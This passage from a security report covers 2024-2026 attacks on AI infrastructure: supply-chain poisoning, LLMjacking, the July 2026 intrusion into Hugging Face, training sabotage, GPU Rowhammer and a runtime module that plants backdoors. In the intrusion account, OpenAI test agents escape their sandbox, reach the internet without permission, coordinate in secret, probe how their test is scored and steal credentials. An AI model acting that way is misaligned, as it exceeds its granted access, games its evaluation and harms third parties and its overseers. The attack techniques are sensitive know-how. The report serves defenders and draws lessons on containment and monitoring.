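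Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the incident to a developer's device and reports no effect on the company's infrastructure. TeamPCP offered to sell what it said were Mistral's code repositories for $25,000, but TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* describes the claim as unverified. The attack also affected two employees at OpenAI. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI said the attackers took only a limited number of credentials from its code repositories.

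### What pinning, signing and isolation would have stopped

Developers can pin a package so that they always install the same version. The safest way is to use a lock file, which records a fingerprint of each package's contents so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. Pinning to a version label alone is weaker, because whoever controls the project may be able to point the label at different code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's labels.

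Signed builds carry a signature that links a package to the project's usual release process. Isolated build machines run each step of a release separately, so that a tool used for testing can't read the publishing keys. Each measure would have limited the attacks in a different way:

| Attack | Pinned versions with fingerprints | Signed builds | Isolated build machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Reject the false package, but every new nightly build needs a new lock file | Expose it if the installer insists on PyTorch's signature | Would not prevent it, but a test machine without keys has less to steal |
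| LiteLLM | Protect users who had fixed an earlier version, and keep the poisoned Trivy out of LiteLLM's release system | Show that the release skipped the usual process, if somebody checks | Keep the scanner away from the publishing keys |
| Lightning | Protect users who had fixed an earlier version | Help only if the attackers went around the usual process | Limit which keys an infected copy can steal |
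| Mistral AI and the other packages of 11 May | Protect users who had fixed an earlier version | Weak, because the worm could misuse genuine release systems | Help if no outside code runs on the machine that publishes |

Pinning packages to specific versions looks like the best protection for a cluster's owner, who can adopt it without waiting for anyone else. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its packages, and the people who used it were unaffected. But pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious, and every owner eventually has to update.

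A malicious package can carry a genuine signature, because the signature shows only which system published the package, and an intruder may have been in that system at the time. TeamPCP's malware could copy access tokens from the memory of the machines that build packages, and the group's malicious versions then passed automated trust checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

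PyPI also recommends waiting, for example for three days, before installing a new release. This would have avoided all the malicious Python packages of 2026 described here, since all were removed within four hours. It would have worked less well against torchtriton, which was available for five days. Waiting also delays security fixes, which is risky with flaws like LMDeploy's that attackers exploit within hours, so some update tools skip the wait for those fixes. Waiting also helps only if somebody finds the malicious code in the meantime. If everyone waited, the researchers who scan new packages would have to find it without crashing machines to alert them.

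### Short-lived credentials and their limits

The token TeamPCP used to break into Trivy in March still worked three weeks after its theft, according to Akamai. Ordinary keys work until somebody cancels them, so a thief can sell them or save them for later. PyPI offers projects short-lived credentials through a feature called Trusted Publishing. The build service confirms the identity of a particular release job, and PyPI gives that job a token that expires soon afterward. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted the feature after the attacks.

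Short-lived credentials would have made the token stolen from Trivy useless long before 19 March. They also reduce the harm from an incomplete clean-up like Trivy's, because forgotten keys expire. But they give little protection once malicious code is running on the machine that receives them. TeamPCP hijacked short-lived tokens in the May wave, and a worm can use such a token as soon as it appears.

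An intruder can also take over the system that issues the credentials. In some cloud break-ins that Google investigated, attackers used a captured account that could create tokens to issue themselves temporary credentials for more powerful accounts. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attacker who exploited the trust between a victim's build system and its cloud account to become an administrator there in under 72 hours. Temporary tokens therefore need narrow permissions as well as short lives, so that a job that publishes one package cannot create administrators.

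### LLMjacking

Stolen keys are easy to sell. In LLMjacking, a thief uses someone else's credentials to run large language models (LLMs) at the owner's expense. The security company Sysdig calls the practice "the new cryptomining", and its name comes from cryptojacking.

Cloud companies charge for models by usage, and often anyone with a valid key can send requests. Someone who steals a key controls the customer's account but not the cluster that runs the model, so LLMjacking by itself isn't a platform takeover. It becomes one when the same key lets the thief rent machines and start jobs on them.

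The first thieves used models that the victim had already switched on. By mid-2024, thieves were switching on models themselves, which CyberInsider reported could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. Google's incident responders have since seen bills of that size. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, puts victims' losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some organisations lost more than $100,000 in a single day, and some lost as much as $1 million before they cut off access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

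Exposed or stolen cloud credentials were the most common way in. Thieves found some keys in public GitHub repositories. A group that Google calls UNC6993 built a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users. UNC6993 persuaded visitors to open the real AI service, copy their current session data and paste it into the page. The visitors had already logged in, so the thieves needed neither their passwords nor a second login step.

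Other criminals resell the access. Researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 from a campaign that found exposed AI services, tested them and sold access, according to Techzine. Underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled on average during 2026, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Resale probably wastes less than mining did, because miners earned only a small fraction of what the computing cost to rent, while buyers of stolen AI accounts want the service the victim is paying for.

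Billing alerts are a weak defence because these thefts happen so quickly. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report in which attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A daily spending report would arrive too late. A fixed limit on requests or spending takes effect immediately, but it may also shut off the company's own service while the thief is using up the allowance.

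### PCPJack, a worm that wants keys

On 28 April 2026 researchers at SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, found a script that began by removing TeamPCP's tools from the machine. They named it PCPJack. It spreads through exposed Docker (a common program for running containers), Kubernetes and Ray services, databases and web applications with known flaws, according to SentinelLABS's *PCPJack*. Once inside a network, it also moves between machines.

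PCPJack removes TeamPCP's miners and installs none, unlike the gangs that fought over Ray clusters, which removed their rivals' miners so that they could run their own. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at SentinelOne, noted that nearly all moderately sophisticated attacks on cloud machines install a miner at some point, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PCPJack Campaign Boots TeamPCP Off Compromised Machines*. She thinks PCPJack's operators make money from fraud, spam, extortion or selling access.

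PCPJack steals credentials for cloud accounts, containers, developer tools and financial services. According to Apostol (2026), in *Cloud Credential Worm ‘PCPJack’ Targets TeamPCP Victims*, a second set of tools that SentinelLABS found with it looks for keys to AI services. A stolen key can still be worth something to a thief after the owner has closed the exposed server, whereas a miner earns money only while it runs, and the load it creates can give it away. An owner who watches only for heavy processor use might think the problem had gone away when PCPJack removed the miner.

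### AI inside breached clouds

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, covers attacks that Google tracked in the second quarter of that year. In some of them, the attackers ran AI for their own use on hijacked machines.

Google suspects that a group it calls UNC6508 installed open-weight models, which anyone can download, in cloud systems the group had broken into. The group has alleged links to China and a history of spying on academic, medical and military research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Google has traced the group's attacks on North American research organisations back to 2023. Some went unnoticed for more than a year, according to Ticong's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (2026).

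Another attacker got into a company's cloud account in April with an exposed GitHub access token. The attacker switched on AI services, installed software for using models, rented machines with GPUs and requested a higher GPU quota, the limit on how many chips the account could rent. The company paid for all of it. Requiring a second person to approve quota increases could have given the company a chance to catch the intruder.

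Google also found that thieves now see models as worth stealing. One group took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless it was paid. In a second case, thieves took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that makes AI media tools and used them for extortion. RAND's analysis of weight theft focused on thieves who want to run the stolen model, but an extortionist can make money without chips or AI skills if the owner fears publication. A specialised medical model may also be far smaller than a leading language model, in which case an egress limit would do little to slow its theft.

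### Computing time that nobody monitors

When thieves used stolen computing time to mine cryptocurrency, the harm was mainly the owner's bill and the work the machines couldn't do. A thief who runs a capable model on a stolen machine can also use the model to help attack other people, and the AI companies have no way to see it happening.

Companies that sell access to models can watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from hacking to fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to improve its safeguards and passed information to the authorities where appropriate. All of this depends on people sending their requests to Anthropic, as an LLMjacker with a stolen key still does. The provider can examine those requests, but they appear to come from the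 victim, which makes it harder to find out who sent them.

When attackers run an open-weight model on a hijacked machine, its developer cannot see how they use it or cut them off by closing an account. The attackers can also remove the model's safety training. The cloud provider may see only that some chips are busy, which is normal for a research institution. Detection then depends on the victim, who has already failed to notice the break-in.

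The attacker doesn't need a large cluster for this. The weights of a model the size of Solar Open would fit easily on a single eight-chip node like Lablup's.

Stolen machines give a state-backed group cover. The spies leave no rental contract or payment, and any attack they launch appears to come from a hospital or university. The group could probably buy or rent its own chips, which would suit long projects better because the owner of a stolen machine may shut it down. The criminals behind another campaign in Google's report gained similar cover by using a coding chatbot from a breached cloud system. They collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

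Attackers could also use a model inside the victim's network to summarize documents there and send out only the short summaries. That would be much harder to notice than copying whole archives, and an egress limit would hardly affect it. Google's findings don't establish that UNC6508 worked this way, but the method would suit a group that spends years inside research networks.

Owners can make such use harder by matching every machine with GPUs to a named project and person, as Ticong advises. On a busy training cluster, this is more useful than an alarm for high load. Owners who find an intruder should cancel the stolen sessions and keys before deleting the intruder's machines, or the intruder can start new ones. Changing the password isn't enough, because any extra servers, scheduled jobs and administrator accounts remain.

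## An autonomous intrusion into Hugging Face's clusters, July 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's clusters while OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack software. Nobody had told them to break in, whereas people chose the victims in the break-ins that Google tracked that year. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month. The other, an unreleased research model trained to persist with hard problems, did most of the damage.

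The models ran as agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out its own steps using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to see the most the models could do. The agents were not permitted to access the internet, but on 8 July they gained access through flaws in an internal service that many test runs shared.

The agents then searched Hugging Face for anything that would help with the test. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and no model had solved 198 of them in OpenAI's own runs, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Some of those 198 may be impossible. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scoring worked.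 OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### From a leaked token to several clusters

The agents first found a machine to work from at Modal, a cloud company, where a customer had set up a sandbox that let anyone on the internet run code. Modal's chief technology officer said in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company's own platform was not breached. The customer, like the owners of open Ray dashboards, had not required a login, which would have kept the agents out.

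On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the site. It confirmed that they allowed changes to the owners' accounts and posted them to the message board. Hugging Face could have prevented this step by scanning uploads for tokens and revoking any it found. But the tokens were probably not essential, because anyone can open a Hugging Face account and publish a dataset.

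Hugging Face shows visitors the first rows of many datasets, and containers called workers open the uploaded files to prepare these previews. Early on Saturday 11 July, the agents uploaded a dataset that pointed to a file on the worker instead of to its own data. The worker opened that file and returned the contents, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. About eleven and a half hours later, the agents used a second flaw to run commands, because the processing software treated some text in a dataset's settings as code. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

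Hugging Face routinely opens files uploaded by strangers, so it has to expect that one of those files will eventually take over a worker. It has since closed the two routes, but a stricter sandbox would also limit the damage from the next unknown flaw. A worker that prepares previews only needs to read one dataset and write one result, so it shouldn't have production credentials or be able to contact the rest of the cluster.

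The agents controlled the captured workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A script on each worker checked the dataset for new instructions every five seconds and uploaded the results there. Blocking connections to outside addresses would not have cut this channel. Hugging Face would have had to restrict which parts of its own site a worker could use.

An agent then used one worker to take administrator control of the node it ran on. The worker's Kubernetes service account could request credentials for other programs, and the worker could also contact the Kubernetes software that manages the node. The agent used both permissions to enter a privileged container and escape from it to the host. Preparing a preview requires neither permission, so least privilege should have prevented this. Workers could also fetch the node's temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service,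 as Wiz had done from another Hugging Face service in 2024.

Shortly before midnight, the agent read a stored secret belonging to the tool that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. With it, the agent listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gained what OpenAI describes as "administrator-equivalent" but read-only access to one connected cluster. Early on 12 July, agents in other test runs started containers in two more clusters, and one of the containers had full access to its host. The agents had gone from running a first command in one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

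Separate credentials for each cluster should have confined the agents to the first one. Admission controls, the rules that determine which containers a cluster accepts, could also have blocked the privileged container. Hugging Face has since tightened its admission controls.

The stored secrets also included a key to Hugging Face's VPN. Late on 12 July the agents used it to enrol the Modal sandbox in the company's private network, which got them past the network rules protecting the company's source code. They downloaded four private code repositories. A VPN that accepted only approved devices would have rejected the sandbox even with a valid key.

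### Thousands of attempts

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, records 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds on average. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed.

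A skilled human team could have found the same weaknesses, but the agents had the advantage of losing very little when an attempt failed. Hundreds of them tried different routes at once, and when one found a flaw, others could copy the technique from the message board. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

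The agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Cancelling credentials one at a time therefore fails against agents that already hold several others. It's better to cut off all the affected machines at the same time and then replace every credential those machines could read.

But the same speed should make such attacks easier to notice, because thousands of failed attempts leave far more records than the few dozen a patient human spy might leave. This helps only if someone is watching and can act on what they see.

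### How each company found out

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a test run that is scanning the internal network; they let it continue | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of a shared service, and take it offline | |
| 7 to 8 July | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet a day later | |
| 11 to 13 July | The tests continue | Agents break in; AI-assisted monitoring flags the intrusion at about the end of this period |
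| 16 July | | Publishes its disclosure without knowing whose agents they were |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reports them | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In May an internal team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. Staff who investigated the 27 June alert found that the agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down the service, responders found unauthorised accounts and software on it. They revoked credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it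 to the service's developer, then let the tests restart two days later.

The repair fixed one flaw but left the agents free to look for another. First responders had found the message board more than a week earlier, but the teams evidently did not share what they knew, and OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the board's significance at the time.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a language model that sorts security alerts, which linked several signals that might each have looked like noise. The disclosure came out on a Thursday and dates the detection to "earlier this week", so full recognition probably took about two days from the first credential theft on Saturday morning. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests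 its weekend cover had been too slow. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

The two companies made the connection almost by accident. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that they had already been revoked because an attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an internal OpenAI server in its own investigation. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

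OpenAI also responded slowly on 19 July compared with how fast the agents moved. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, took over a node and became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster in OpenAI's own research environment. This platform takeover was separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

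OpenAI now has monitors that read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. It says these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the claim knowing what to look for. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because in June people received a warning, understood much of it and let the run continue.

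### The damage and its limits

The agents took credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and messaging system, along with private source code and data. The largest file that OpenAI lists was a 731 MB private copy of CyberGym, an older test of hacking ability. The agents also uploaded some stolen data to public datasets on Hugging Face, in at least one case after encrypting it.

Altered models would have been the worst outcome for Hugging Face's users, because millions of people download files from the site and run them. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and found nothing wrong when it checked container images and published packages. However, the agents did change a private code repository and made its automatic build system run a small program that contacted an outside server. Nobody merged the change, so it never reached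 users.

OpenAI's account of the stolen material lists no model weights. That may have more to do with what the agents were looking for than with how well Hugging Face protected the weights. A thief with the same access would probably have searched for customers' private models first.

The agents were also fairly cautious. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's longer report, told Forlini that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud in a mode that only simulates the result. A criminal group with similar agents would have no reason to be so careful, so the damage here is a poor guide to what the next such attack might do. OpenAI also found that the agents had used accounts on other services, but it reported nothing there on the scale of the Hugging Face breach.

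### Logs that hosted models would not read

Hugging Face needed to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. It first used commercial AI models running on their providers' machines. But the logs were full of attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked many of the requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, as Forlini reported.

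The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken. Running the model themselves also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to test a capable model on their own hardware before they need it. The advice is sensible, though it also suits the company's business of hosting open models. Small companies without suitable chips will find it harder to follow. Providers of commercial models could help by approving known investigators in advance, so that filters don't block a victim's requests during an attack. Hugging Face did not call for weaker safeguards, and said it was sharing its experience with the providers.

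### The repairs

Both companies rebuilt the machines the agents had controlled. An intruder with administrator rights can hide programs and accounts almost anywhere, so it's safer to start from a clean copy than to search for them. OpenAI had already seen material left over from the attack help an intruder. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and other material from the earlier attack in a readable cache, and used them to become administrators again.

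OpenAI's other repairs try to contain an agent that has already beaten one control:

| Repair | What it changes | Why it was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines for risky code | Each sandbox gets its own operating-system kernel | On 19 July agents used a recently published Linux flaw to get from a container to its node |
| Two network barriers | One limits the sandbox and another limits the cluster around it | An agent that takes over its sandbox may be able to switch off a barrier there |
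| No indirect routes out | Risky jobs can't reach the internet through another service, except for a controlled cache where the work requires it | Agents had used shared services to get around the ban on direct access |
| Fixed network boundaries | Jobs can't change their own limits or open new connections to the outside | Agents had created public entrances to part of OpenAI's research environment |
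| Tripwires | Decoys raise an alarm when something touches them | Agents that try every door are likely to try a false one |
| Fast shutdown | Staff can stop all jobs of one type, or all runs of one test | Responders took hours to stop the tests on 19 July |

OpenAI first made the sandboxes stricter in the days after the attack and removed the shared package service from that research environment. Its plan also covers any remaining supporting service. Even a perfect firewall around a virtual machine gives little protection if the machine can send requests to a badly protected service that has internet access.

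The new rules for alerts may be the most useful change. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. At the agents' average pace on 11 July, a 30-minute delay would still have allowed about 160 actions, but that is far fewer than several days' worth.

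Much of this work was unfinished when OpenAI published its report, including the company-wide shutdown tools. The repairs have also had little outside scrutiny. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings and suggested improvements, but it was working as OpenAI's adviser.

### Do familiar principles still hold?

OpenAI's main lesson for security is that least privilege, separation and strong authentication remain "as vital as ever", but that no single control will hold against agents like these, so it recommends several independent controls for each purpose. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the attack as a new kind of threat, because that makes its own failure look less avoidable. Because it sells AI, it also has a commercial interest in recommending that defenders use more of it.

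The attack supports the first part of the lesson. Agents found new flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing, but afterwards they mostly used excessive permissions and badly placed credentials. Narrow permissions worked where they were in place. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a node's temporary credentials and could read information about that node, but Kubernetes refused its requests for secrets and wider listings.

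Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI's sandbox failed because every agent could reach a shared component with network access, an old mistake that he calls "just bad design". Browser makers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break a sandbox, so they add further barriers behind it. He is right about the design, and OpenAI's decision to let the run continue in June was an ordinary management failure. But his title goes too far, because hundreds of agents searching in parallel gave defenders much less time to correct ordinary mistakes.

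The second part of OpenAI's lesson depends on what "independent" means. Hugging Face protected its source code with a private network and separate credentials, but the keys to both were among the secrets stored in its Kubernetes clusters. An intruder who could read those secrets could get through both layers, so in practice they were closer to one.

A second layer of defense can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through a barrier. An attacker who makes 17,613 attempts is almost certain to succeed. If each attempt has to get through two such independent barriers at once, its chance falls to one in a million, and the chance that any of the 17,613 attempts succeeds is less than 2%.

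But the agents rarely had to beat two barriers at once, because they kept what they had gained at one stage and started the next from there. Under those conditions, each barrier takes about a thousand attempts on average, so a second one only doubles the work. At the pace of 11 July, a second barrier would have delayed the agents by about three hours. That is enough time for a team that has to pause a suspicious run within 30 minutes, but OpenAI took five and a half hours on 19 July.

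## Tampering with models during training and service, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's agents apparently left Hugging Face's public models alone in July 2026, but tampering with a model can be hard to detect. Jobs still finish, chips stay busy and users get fluent answers, even though the model is no longer the one its owner meant to train or serve. Owners are slow to suspect an intruder, partly because large clusters often malfunction on their own.

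### Faults that sabotage could pass for

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. An attacker who crashed the job once a day would have raised the average from about eight interruptions a day to nine.

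Larger clusters fail more often. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) list 678 unexpected interruptions of a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. At 100,000 chips, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job would take up to ten minutes, leaving 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by letting most of the chips keep training while a failed group recovers.

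ByteDance reported 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones over three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). In an implicit failure, the job deteriorates without an error message. ByteDance noticed these when certain training measurements jumped fivefold. Its totals are much higher than Meta's, probably because it counted smaller incidents or many more jobs.

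*Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware cleared 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs. An operator who sees a problem disappear after a restart has little reason to look for an intruder. But good diagnosis makes sabotage harder to hide. Meta explained all but seven of its 678 interruptions, so an attacker there would have had to imitate a particular fault to go unnoticed.

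### One slow worker

A saboteur can delay a whole training run by slowing one worker, without crashing anything. Every training step waits for the slowest worker, so one running at 80% of normal speed makes the step take 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as long. Meta's steps normally last about 20 seconds, so one such worker could stretch them to 25. At that rate, a 100-day run would take 125 days. The effect is smaller if the slowdown affects only part of the worker's step.

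Slow workers, which engineers call stragglers, are common. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, cites a five-month record in which stragglers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of the chip time. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found no sign that stragglers affected larger jobs more, which suggests that job size has little to do with the causes. Midday heat also contributed to a 1 to 2% variation in Llama 3's training speed over the day.

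Finding a slow chip is difficult because every chip appears slow when one of them is. Meta's engineers built a tool that looks for the chip that is last to join each exchange of results. To test it on stalled jobs, they caused about 1,500 failures on purpose, and the tool identified the right machine 97.8% of the time. Operators can use such a tool to find which machine to replace, but not to determine whether somebody slowed it down deliberately.

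### Wrong numbers without an error message

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces wrong results without any error message. For example, a slightly defective chip may get a multiplication wrong only when it is hot. In its *Gemini* (2023) report, Google expected such faults to affect training every week or two. In Meta's later job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors or silent corruption. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

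The damage spreads because the chips add their results together after each step. If one chip produces a wrong number, every chip receives a wrong total, which doesn't show where the error came from. Smaller errors may go unnoticed. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that a model's weights can drift from their correct values while its loss, the running measure of its mistakes, looks about normal.

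Researchers have found ways to protect training from accidental faults with fairly little extra computation. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious changes to the weights and repeat the latest step when they find one. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, add checks around the most vulnerable calculations, which lengthens training by 1.65 to 6.76%. Both teams tested small models, with at most about 1.3 billion parameters, and assumed that faults are not deliberate. A saboteur who knows what triggers the detector can make many changes that are each too small to trigger it.

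### The intern at ByteDance

The best-known allegation of sabotage during training concerns an insider rather than a break-in. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with its AI models. The company then sued him, alleging that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode (2024). ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that suing an intern, and for so much, is unusual in China.

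Marketing-Interactive reported that online rumours put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and more than 8,000 GPUs, and that ByteDance denied this. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the figure at $10 million. ByteDance said that its official projects and other business had not suffered. It has an interest in playing down the harm, but it also had a reason to claim high damages in court, and it asked for far less than the rumours suggested.

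If the allegation is true, someone with ordinary access disrupted training for weeks. RAND's recommended controls against insiders would have helped, especially requiring a second person to approve every code change.

### Bits flipped by a neighbour's program

Someone who shares a chip with a model may be able to damage the model without permission to change it. Memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in long rows. If a program opens the same row rapidly and repeatedly, charge can leak from the rows beside it and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This attack, called Rowhammer, had worked on ordinary computer memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, first made it work on the memory of a discrete Nvidia GPU.

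The attack used an A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. The attacker and the victim took turns on the card, with its error correction off, as it usually is by default. The attacker searched for bits that would flip, then released the piece of memory that contained one. The victim's program then stored its model in that piece.

Changing one bit can be enough to ruin a model because of how computers store numbers. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, some of which hold an exponent that sets the size of the number. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical small weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. A number that large overwhelms the model's later calculations. The most accurate of the five image-recognition models fell from 80% accuracy to less than 0.1%. The attacker needed about eight tries on average to hit a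 weight that mattered.

The attack is limited. Lin and colleagues found eight flippable bits in the memory they searched. Of the four they tried on the models, two did almost no harm. They found no flippable bits on the A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory. The attack also doesn't work across hardware partitions, or under confidential computing, which gives each customer a whole chip. The researchers' main advice was to turn on error correction, which slowed AI programs by 3 to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory.

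A year later, the same laboratory showed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) that error correction was not enough. Its new method hammered the vulnerable rows much harder and flipped up to 23,500 times as many bits. The A6000's error correction can repair one wrong bit in every 16 bytes and detect two, but three can get past it. With correction on, the researchers caused about one two-bit error an hour. Each crashed the card until somebody reset it, which can take 20 minutes in a cloud. They also found one three-bit error that the card "corrected" to another wrong value without warning.

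The researchers then used both kinds of error to take administrator control of the host computer. The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. They did not show that they could ruin a model's accuracy with error correction on, but an intruder with administrator rights can rewrite the weights directly. The attack failed on the newer cards they tried and on those with HBM, the type of memory used in chips like the H100, so it threatens rented workstation cards more than large training clusters.

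Both attacks could easily be mistaken for faulty hardware. Reloading a model that GPUHammer has damaged restores the intact weights from storage, so the problem seems to be over. In the 2026 tests, the card's status report listed it as eligible for replacement after 18 hours of hammering. Operators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

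Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, and the GPUThor researchers planned to release their code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing among research institutions, noted that the attack had no number in the public catalogue of flaws. Scanners that rely on those numbers will presumably miss it.

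### A malicious module in the software that runs models

Runtimes are programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip. They accept add-on modules from other developers because no single developer can support every chip, and they let those modules work directly on the model's numbers for speed. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious module for ONNX Runtime, a popular runtime. An attacker could deliver such a module in a poisoned package, much as TeamPCP did with its key-stealing code.

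The module mainly strengthens a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a secret mark. Attackers usually need to add many marked examples to the training data to plant a backdoor. In tests on three standard image collections, a backdoor planted with one marked picture worked at most 3.2% of the time without the module and 92 to 98% of the time with it.

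An accomplice first adds a faint pattern of noise to the marked picture, and the module searches each batch of training data for that pattern. When it finds the picture, it removes the noise, keeps a copy and feeds the copy back in with the next 200 batches. It also multiplies the picture's effect on the weights by five, and together these steps give one picture about as much influence as a thousand.

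The finished model is hard to tell from a clean one. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two percentage points, and its file had the same size and structure. Filters that search training data for suspicious clusters found nothing, since one picture doesn't form a cluster. Deleting the module afterwards would not remove the backdoor, which is already in the weights.

The module can also leak secrets. Rahaman and colleagues used it to hide a model's training settings in tiny changes to the weights, and recovered all 14 bits in each of 57 runs. An egress limit would not stop this leak if the owner publishes the weights.

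The backdoor tests used small image classifiers, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a large language model. The attacker also has to get both the module and the picture into the same training run. PyTorch, which most language-model developers use, exposes less to add-on modules than ONNX Runtime does.

### A DeepSeek model without refusals

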